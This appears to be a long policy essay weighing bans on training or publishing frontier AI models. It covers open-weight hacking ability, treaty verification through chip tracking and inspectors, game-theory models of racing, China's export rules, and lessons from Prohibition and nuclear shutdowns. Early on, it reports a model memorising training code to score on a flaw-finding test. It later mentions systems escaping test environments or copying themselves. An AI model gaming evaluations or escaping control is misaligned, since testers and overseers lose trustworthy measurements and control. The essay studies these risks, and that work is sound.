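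Some of this apparent skill may be memory. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test of finding flaws in code, run by the security company Irregular. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed code it remembered from training, which can let a model spot where a tester has altered the original. In a separate test of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open model. Researchers at Anthropic also used it to find previously unknown flaws, which are harder to explain by memory.

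The most practical evidence comes from *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, which reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for these fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. A skilled human could do this too, but the model is faster and cheaper, and people without the skill can use it. Defenders can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, so the lasting marginal risk may be much smaller than the initial one.

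### How far open models trail closed ones

If an open model can do only what closed models did some months earlier, defenders have those months to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap for general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

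Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and finds a larger gap when the questions are private, perhaps because developers tune their models to public questions.

| Measurement | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 6 |
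| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 |

For a law aimed at hacking, the middle rows matter more than the first one. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro at hacking, so its overall score probably overstates how dangerous it is in a hacker's hands. All these figures also compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Companies have stronger unreleased models, so their own defenders have a longer lead than the figures show.

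The newsletter writer Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models are now so close to the frontier that restricting American closed models no longer keeps hacking ability from criminals. This seems overstated, because even if criminals will probably get each ability eventually, a delay of half a year gives a software company time to use the closed model to find and repair many flaws first.

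### What an American ban would prevent

Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. By then, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had been available for nearly four weeks. It scored 337 on Raschka's index, compared with 323 for Ergo. If Congress had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, a criminal could have downloaded the stronger Kimi model instead. A criminal who wanted a model specialized in hacking could have used GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, which ranks first among open models in Epoch AI's comparison. The ban would therefore have prevented almost nothing unless Ergo was better than both models at something dangerous.

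The ban would still have done harm. Some of Ergo's users would have paid for a closed service, while others would have turned to Chinese models, which have their own risks. According to the Manhattan Institute, the consulting firm Booz Allen found in June 2026 that three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The institute proposes almost the opposite of a ban. Under its plan, the leading American companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation, and in return the law would let them cooperate on security without fear of antitrust suits.

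A ban on *using* Chinese open models might protect American businesses from hidden faults in the code those models write, although there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted any. The ban would not stop a criminal from downloading the same weights. It would also be hard to define. Schnapper-Casteras asks whether it would cover a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a later version that a European company hosted.

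An American release ban would prevent more if a company wanted to publish its best model. Three leading Chinese open models, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, were 130, 95 and 64 days behind the closed frontier when their weights were released. On that record, a ban would delay public access to frontier-level ability by two to four months in general, and perhaps by six or seven for hacking. The leading American companies now keep their best weights private without a law, so a ban would mainly guard against one of them deciding to publish.

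China may restrict some releases itself. Its draft export rules would ban exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, according to The Indian Express. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, American releases would have no foreign substitutes, and the case for an American ban would be much stronger.

### The first model with a dangerous ability

The argument about substitutes fails for a model that would be the first to give the public a dangerous ability. Any harm people did with that ability would count as marginal risk, at least until someone else published an equivalent.

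How much a ban would help depends on how long a defence takes to prepare. Suppose a closed model shows that it can exploit software flaws and help design viruses, defenders start work immediately, and a foreign company publishes an equivalent model six months later. If repairing the flaws takes four months and preparing for the viruses takes three years, defenders would have finished only the repairs by the time the foreign model is published.

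| | Months of exposure to new hacking attacks | Months of exposure to new viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 4 | 36 |
| National ban, foreign release after 6 months | 0 | 30 |
| Worldwide ban lasting 3 years | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a national ban solves the hacking problem but removes only a sixth of the exposure to biological attack. In practice, it would not solve the hacking problem completely, because some hospitals and factories never install updates. If Amodei is right that biological defence takes years, a single country can do little about the danger that most justifies restricting release. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons made with AI, because it would be in China's interest too.

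A government could apply this reasoning without banning all open release. It could forbid publishing a model with a specified dangerous ability if no published model already had it, and lift the restriction once defences were ready. Moonshot says it follows a similar rule for hacking, and aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of what AI can do. Such a law would need tests before release, since nobody can identify the first dangerous model from its size alone.

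It would also have to set a limit on total risk. Otherwise, ten companies could each publish a model slightly more helpful to a would-be poisoner than the last, without any of them crossing a clear line.

### Weights and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, so it may limit Congress's power to restrict publishing model weights. The leading cases date from the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, including by posting it on the internet.

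Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. They also objected that the government's licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no proper review by a court. The ruling is not a binding precedent because the appeals court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they could do so.

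Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable decision in 2000, when another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that the government may still regulate what code does if its reasons are good enough. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did.

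Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because no human wrote the numbers and nobody can read billions of them to learn what the developer thinks. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and scientists can share them so that others can check and extend their results.

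If courts treated weights like the DVD program, the government would have to show that a release ban served an important interest other than suppressing ideas and did not burden much more speech than necessary. This test resembles the necessity condition. A narrow law against publishing models that can help people make pandemic viruses would have a good chance of surviving. A ban on every release above a compute threshold would be more vulnerable, because it would also cover models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. A licensing law would be easier to defend if it met the objections of Bernstein's judges by including precise criteria for refusal, a short deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a court.

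## Whether a ban could be enforced, and at what cost

An American court can stop an American company from training or publishing a model, but it has no power over a laboratory in Beijing. The harm a ban prevents therefore depends on how much of the forbidden work stops. But the harm it causes depends largely on how governments enforce it, and the measures that make a ban hard to escape are also the most intrusive.

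### Where the work could go

Banned work could continue in another country, in a secret project, or in a military programme that the ban exempts. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty mentioned earlier, expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

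A paused leader may have somewhat longer, because its rivals would have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower's progress like this:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × gap

The second term means that the follower closes about a tenth of the gap each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower learns less from it each month. Gan takes two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project: the follower starts six months behind, and it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both figures hold in the model only if 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. The 12-month figure is therefore an assumption, though the mechanism is plausible.

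In the hypothetical ledger for bans, a national ban lost 5 units over a year if a foreign copy appeared after three months, and gained 10 if it appeared after six. This assumed that the harm was spread evenly over the year, as with fraud. A delay would only postpone a single catastrophe, unless people used the time to make the foreign system safer or negotiate a treaty.

A country that slows down alone could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total risk if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up and have highly capable systems too. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

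Training a frontier model in secret is difficult today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the number of chips needed at 10,000 to 100,000, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Hiding a training run will get easier as chips spread. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand.

Military sites are harder to monitor because a government may refuse to admit a rival's inspectors even if it is obeying the ban, so the rival cannot tell whether it is complying. If the law exempts national security altogether, Bostrom expects AI work to move from civilian companies to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.

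A release ban is easier to enforce domestically, because releases are public and few companies have frontier weights to release. It doesn't stop foreign releases, and Chinese open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Once weights are public, the state would have to find everyone who runs them, and running them takes only a few chips.

### A treaty with inspectors

Scher and colleagues propose to address displacement with a coalition led by the United States and China. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they did not. Much of the draft covers how each side could check that the other was keeping to the 10^24-operation cap on training runs.

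Governments would first look for existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would move the chips into monitored data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside these centres. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them.

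Inspectors with continuing physical access to the data centres would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. Devices built into the chips might later do some of this checking. Companies could use only methods approved by inspectors in medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

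Scher and colleagues reject a system in which countries simply declare their chips, because each side would assume the other was hiding some. More intrusive checks have a precedent in the START treaties, under which, Barnett points out, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a data centre, unlike a missile silo, has many uses, so inspectors would have to work out what the chips are doing, and might learn commercial or military secrets in the process.

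Inspectors can expose a secret violation, but they cannot physically stop a government from expelling them and openly training on chips it already has. If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept a less secure treaty and leave the chips running so that people can keep using today's AI.

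### How better methods shrink the cluster

A fixed limit on cluster size would weaken as training methods improved. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a violator would need a third as many chips as the year before to train an equally capable model in the same time. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

Someone secretly running 16 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would need about 200 years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today. The table shows how long an equally capable model would take if methods kept improving after the ban began.

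| Years after the ban begins | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 years | 198 years |
| 1 | 66 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 22 years | 20 days |
| 3 | 7 years | 8 hours |
| 5 | 10 months | – |

The 16-chip limit would work for several years at the slower rate but fail in the second year at the faster one. The calculation may overstate what a violator could do, since 16 chips may not have enough memory to train a very large model. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible safeguard.

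Governments could respond by lowering the limit. After two years at the slower rate, two chips would be as useful as 16 are now. At 2025 prices, a rule meant for half-million-dollar clusters would then cover equipment worth about $60,000, which many small firms and university departments own. A year later, less than one chip would match today's 16. If governments kept lowering the limit, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, which is why they want limits on research.

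Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, asks when governments would lose the ability to impose a ban. He lists 15 developments that could cause this and rates how reversible each is. Governments could probably remedy a lack of international trust or credible penalties. Recovering chips that had spread around the world would be difficult, and making people forget a better training method would be almost impossible.

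Creating a dangerous model is also almost irreversible, because nobody can prove that a model no longer exists. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies as it proceeds. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. This is a weakness in the bills before Congress and Parliament. Sanders and Casar's bill would have a new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the British bill would have courts order the weights destroyed, but a foreign government could not confirm that either had happened.

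Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they may not notice when they pass a point of no return. This is a good argument for cheap preparations, such as chips that report their location, but a much weaker one for an immediate ban. The same uncertainty will exist in later years, so it cannot by itself show when a ban should start.

### Whether rivals would hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing AI companies would slow down without any law. Each company chooses how fast to advance, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

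A company's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If both race, profits therefore grow by *α* − *β* a year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow by only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk. Two equally advanced companies do better by slowing down together if

yearly risk from racing > (1 − g)(α − β)

In the model, if racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety knowledge advances at half speed, slowing down is more profitable once the risk exceeds 10 percent a year. Below that, selfish companies prefer to race, even though a risk of 5 percent a year would horrify everyone else. These companies care about losing profits but ignore deaths, so executives who valued their own lives would slow down at a lower risk.

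Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low, and that racing is no longer stable when the risk is high enough. In between, racing and slowing down are both stable, because each company will do what it expects the other to do. A law or treaty could therefore make a large difference in this range just by changing those expectations. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its progress can build up a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

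Gan applies similar reasoning to a treaty that lasts for years. Each country gains from a joint pause because a catastrophe becomes less likely, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring deters this only if the other country would find out in time to restart its own programme. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, doubling total computing power every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret project could need to match the most advanced AI built before it.

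In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

| Assumption | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 |
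| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, the two countries would pause for 60 months, from 2035 to 2040, and Scher and colleagues think their halt might last for decades. By Gan's figures, neither would hold without much cheaper monitoring or a slower build-up of chips. Policing a pause would also be harder if the rivals were more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

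The month in which cooperation fails depends on payoffs that Gan assumed, so it is not a reliable forecast. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests limiting the production of chips as well as their use. Gan also counts only the money and effort of monitoring, but some scholars of arms control think the main obstacle is that letting a rival see enough to be reassured also shows it how to attack.

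### What China has proposed

The United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* adds that they set up a crisis line for advanced AI. Both are small steps compared with letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

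On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately, before the rules were final.

The forbidden AI exports include systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves (Colville, *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). A frontier model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion *parameters* (the numbers that make up its weights), took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) names Kimi K3 as a model above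 the size threshold.

China's proposed export controls would be less strict for open models. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. Other exports involving open-source development could receive automatic licences, which let them go ahead once the company has registered. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

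These rules would not stop displacement from an American training ban, because a Chinese company could still train any model and use it at home. They might limit open releases of models that are unusually good at hacking. For other models, Colville thinks it is unclear whether automatic licensing will be mere paperwork or a new way to control what companies publish.

The draft is mixed evidence about whether China would join a treaty. The ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and dangerous tools away from "non-state actors", and officials have shown they can write measurable limits into a rule. But according to ChinaTalk, the same list has in recent years mainly named technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The draft's export restrictions are consistent with both fear of the technology and a desire to keep an advantage.

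### Prison and unclear definitions

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar's bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers, and for individuals without a company, who break the law recklessly. The bill might therefore expose a hobbyist working alone to prison but not a junior engineer at a company. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

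Severe penalties do more damage when the offence is unclear. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects a new model to earn $10 billion, but its lawyers see a 2 percent chance that a court will call the model a superintelligence and dissolve the company. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the company drops the model, even though it is 98 percent likely to be legal. So an unclear ban also stops work that legislators meant to allow, and nobody records that loss.

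*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to definitions such as "whatever could lead to human extinction", because a court could apply them with confidence only after the disaster. Nuclear agreements instead use quantities that an inspector can weigh, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The paper calls for equally precise limits on what AI systems can do, such as copy themselves without help. It warns that legislators may settle for compute thresholds, which companies will learn to get around.

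The same article calls for *strict liability*, under which a company is liable even if it was careful and meant no harm. This suits fines, as in laws on defective products, but fits badly with prison, since developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. The lawyer also warns that rich companies treat fines as a business expense. For a ban defined by a model's abilities, then, fines seem too weak and prison seems unfair.

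A compute threshold largely avoids this problem, because anyone who exceeds the limit probably did so knowingly. But it also forbids harmless models, and it would forbid more of them as governments lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient methods. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel revise the limit whenever tests show that a model has matched earlier ones with fewer operations. This would keep the threshold closer to the real danger, but work that was legal one year might be a crime the next.

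### Watching computers and researchers

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe what a lasting compute limit would require. Governments would keep a worldwide register of AI chips and track each one from the factory to its owner. Sellers would check their customers' identities, as banks do. Some chips would have built-in caps on how many operations they could perform, or hardware that prevented people from linking them into larger clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of these devices are not yet ready.

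Few people would notice the enforcement of a ban at first. Ordinary computer users have no reason to own an H100 chip, and companies already report a good deal to governments about dangerous materials. Enforcement would affect more people if violators learned to train one model across many small clusters connected over the internet. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of traffic between the clusters, which would mean monitoring the traffic of people who had done nothing wrong.

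Limits on research would be less visible but would interfere more directly with free inquiry. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to track what these people work on. Barnett notes that the small number also makes a secret programme easier to detect, because other researchers would notice if it hired many of the best.

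Such limits might slow the safety research that is supposed to end the ban. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and that genuine safety research can also make them more capable. An inspector who wanted to be certain of stopping capabilities research would have to forbid some safety research too. Scher and colleagues want the rules to be as narrow as possible but leave many of the details to negotiators.

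Supporters of a long ban therefore have to choose between restricting research and monitoring more and more computers. Strict limits on research would slow the decline in the size of cluster that inspectors must look for, so most people's computers could stay private. Both options are intrusive, but restricting research affects far fewer people and seems the lesser evil. However, it relies on stopping ideas from spreading, which is harder to verify than the number of chips someone has.

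### Force against a country that refuses

The hardest case is a nation that rejects the ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would want to build a superintelligence, because its leaders would die along with everyone else. If one pressed on despite international pressure, they think the treaty's members might have to use military force, and they would accept "even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate". As a precedent, they cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

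Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might take the gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They consider those odds wildly wrong. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was also 5 percent. A government could therefore put the risk at 5 percent by agreeing with a typical researcher, without misunderstanding the science.

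Suppose an attack on a foreign data centre had a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The expected death toll would be 10 million, so the attack would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. This is why people who put the risk of extinction very high are willing to consider force. But the policy would be dangerous if they were wrong, because the government ordering the attack would be relying on its own estimate of what was inside the building. Scher and colleagues include a procedure for settling disputes, partly to prevent unnecessary attacks.

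Force is also least useful against the United States and China, which matter most because they lead in AI. Both have many nuclear weapons, whereas Iran had none in 2025, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. In Gan's model, a country that catches the other cheating responds by restarting its own development. That threat is more believable than bombing, but carrying it out would end the ban.

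### Ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He presents them as plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. Three concern displacement: the work moves to less scrupulous people, the armed forces take it over, or countries cheat on a treaty and accuse one another of cheating. The evidence for these is fairly good, since Chinese companies are close behind American ones and countries have cheated on arms treaties before, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

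A pause could also create an *overhang*. If chips and training methods kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. Computing power that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in five years. If methods also improved threefold a year, they would multiply that growth by 243, for a combined gain of about 250,000-fold.

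Good evidence supports the existence of both trends, but they might not continue under a ban. Investors build data centres partly because they expect better models, and would probably build fewer if nobody could train one. There is no direct evidence that the leap would be more dangerous than steady progress, because no country has imposed and then lifted such a pause. Supporters can reply that governments could raise the threshold in steps instead of removing it all at once, and that a treaty could limit chip production and research, which a national ban could do only within its own country.

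Bostrom also worries that the agencies enforcing a pause might become so powerful that the future turns "in a more totalitarian direction", and that a military exemption would make it easier for a government to use AI in a coup. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who expect intervention to protect the companies that are already ahead. Nobody has observed either effect of an AI ban, but the proposals for one are some evidence for both. Scher and colleagues would give the leading role to a council that at first had only two members, the United States and China. Barnett suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and letting them rent computing power from large data centres, which would make chips easier to track but small firms more dependent on big ones. A pause on training would also leave today's leading companies selling the best models anyone could legally offer.

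Scher and colleagues reply that an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power even more than a ban would. They would also limit the new authorities' powers and make their work open to scrutiny. The reply is strong if superintelligence is possible soon and its owners could control it. The second condition is in tension with the main argument for a ban, which is that nobody could control a superintelligence. Supporters can still say that either the machine or its owners would end up in control, and that both outcomes are bad. But someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has to compare the powers governments would gain under a ban with the more ordinary power of large companies, and could easily prefer the companies.

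A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, another delay seems reasonable, and the people in charge may always be ones who can wait because they are neither very old nor very ill. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single dominant power or a worldwide authority left nowhere else for AI development to continue. The evidence that a pause would become permanent is only indirect. The conditions for ending the various bans are demanding, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that 80 years "might well be enough", though most people now alive would not live to see the end of a pause that long.

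A ban could also collapse too soon. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to race against it. But a ban enforced badly enough to let secret projects through is unlikely to last forever, so a critic should not count both collapse and permanence at full weight against the same proposal.

A pause could also do harm while it lasts. Poorly written rules might produce paperwork instead of safety, as happens fairly often with regulation in general. A recession might make people more hostile to one another, but this is a guess, and the size of the effect would depend on how much existing AI people could keep using. The world would also remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. This last harm follows from the models above. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, existing systems can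 cause a disaster during a pause, although the risk falls as safety knowledge improves.

Bostrom's remaining concerns are political. A pause that came too early, or a warning that nothing bad followed, might make people ignore later warnings. The 2023 letter offers some evidence against this, since the companies did not pause and no catastrophe followed, yet legislators in two countries introduced bans three years later. Bostrom also fears that campaigning could provoke violence, make rival governments see AI as more valuable, or unite the industry against safety work. Barnett reports that AI companies have lobbied heavily and that one apparently paid for an AI-written news site attacking critics. But companies have also lobbied against much milder rules, so this does not show that calls for a pause caused the hostility. Bostrom adds that such calls might help even if they fail, for example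 by making governments more willing to fund safety research.

### Costs of a national ban and of a treaty

Some costs arise under any training ban, because a treaty still needs national laws behind it. Others depend on how many countries take part.

| Cost | National ban | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Prison terms, unclear offences, harmless models forbidden | Yes | Yes |
| Work moves to other countries | Severe | Mainly to countries that refuse to join |
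| Military work continues | Likely if the law exempts it | Less likely if inspectors can enter military sites |
| Rivals learn secrets through inspections | No | Yes |
| Tracking of chips and researchers | At home | Worldwide |
| Chips and methods build up before the ban ends | Mostly abroad | Less, if the treaty limits both |
| War over enforcement | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Ban becomes permanent | One legislature can repeal it | Harder to undo, with nowhere else for the work to go |

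A release ban avoids many of these burdens. It needs no data-centre inspectors or limits on research if the government applies it only to the few companies with frontier weights, and not to everyone who has downloaded a model. An international agreement on release could rely mostly on each country watching its own leading developers, though this would not stop theft or deliberate leaks.

For a training ban, duration matters as much as the number of countries. Bostrom describes a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Over six months, training methods would not improve enough to make small hidden clusters dangerous, at least at the slower rate in the table, so governments would hardly need to restrict research or track every chip. On Gan's figures, the suspension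 would also end while each country still had plenty of time to respond to cheating. Enforcement would do the most harm during a halt of many years, which supporters want because they doubt that anyone could make superintelligence safe in six months.

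## What earlier bans achieved and what they cost

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on frontier AI, so every estimate of such a ban's effects is a forecast. But governments have restricted other things, and economists have studied what changed afterwards. The cases below differ from one another and from AI in ways that affect what we can learn from them.

| Ban | Who could break it | Ease of catching them | Demand from ordinary people | Harm feared |
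|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alcohol Prohibition, 1920–33 | Anyone with a still | Low | Very strong | Illness, poverty and violence |
| Nuclear shutdowns after 2011 | A few power companies | Very high | Strong for electricity | A rare regional disaster |
| US drug approval since 1962 | Drug companies | High, since they sell openly | Strong among patients | Injury to thousands |
| US virus funding pause, 2014–17 | Laboratories with federal grants | High | Almost none | A pandemic |
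| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Governments | Low | None | Mass death |
| Ban on training frontier AI | A few companies, for now | High while training needs huge data centres | Strong for the products | Up to extinction |
| Ban on publishing weights | A few developers, then anyone with a copy | High for a release, low for copies | Strong | Misuse, perhaps a pandemic |

### Alcohol Prohibition

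From January 1920 to December 1933 the US Constitution forbade people to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks, but drinking them was not a crime.

Illegal alcohol sales went unrecorded, so economists have to infer how much people drank during Prohibition. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel estimated it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, rose within several years to between 60 and 70 percent, and stayed about the same just after repeal. Prohibition therefore looked far more successful in its first year or two than it turned out to be.

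Comparing drinking during Prohibition with drinking before it probably makes the ban look too effective, because drinking per head had already been falling for years, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers Prohibition a failure, points out. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2004), Dills and Miron tried to separate the ban's effect from other influences by comparing states' death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes. They concluded that national Prohibition cut these deaths by only 10 to 20 percent. Even that may overstate the lasting effect on drinking, because cirrhosis deaths fall soon after people drink less but can take years to rise when they drink more.

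*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Miron's suggested explanations include that forbidding alcohol made it more attractive, and that prices did not rise much because illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations at little cost.

Dills and Miron also found that state bans had hardly any effect on cirrhosis. They don't show why, but drinkers in a dry state could often buy alcohol in a wet one next door. A national AI ban would face the same difficulty.

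Prohibition also caused deaths. Gangs could not take business disputes to court, so they settled them with guns, and people died from drinking industrial alcohol that the government had required manufacturers to poison. In the 1920s about 7 Americans in 100,000 died of cirrhosis each year, so a cut of 10 to 20 percent saved one or two lives per 100,000 a year. The recorded murder rate rose by nearly three per 100,000 between 1920 and 1933. If Prohibition caused about half of that rise, it added roughly as many murders as it prevented cirrhosis deaths. Historians dispute how much of the rise it caused, partly because the national figures came to cover more states over the period.

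Prohibition is a better comparison for a ban on open release than for a ban on training. It weakened as thousands of small producers learned to meet a steady demand, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model. Many people could copy and share published weights, which is easier than running a still. Demand for banned models might be weaker than demand for alcohol was, because people could still use older models legally, while Prohibition left drinkers with few legal alternatives.

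A partly effective ban also does less good when the danger is a single catastrophe. Under Prohibition, each drink prevented did some good even if the neighbours kept drinking. But suppose ten AI projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, so that the chance of at least one doing so is 65 percent. A ban as effective as Prohibition at its best would close seven of them and still leave a 27 percent chance of catastrophe.

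### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

Evasion was hardly possible in Japan after March 2011, when a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. The reactors had supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. Power companies replaced that supply mostly by burning imported coal, gas and oil, and raised electricity prices.

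Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, investigated whether people then died because they could not afford to keep warm. They studied 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Electricity prices rose at different times and by different amounts, largely because some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. When the price rose by 10 percent, households used about 3 percent less electricity a month or two later. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more, mainly through heart and circulatory disease.

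Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in those cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be over 4,500 if the same pattern held everywhere. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

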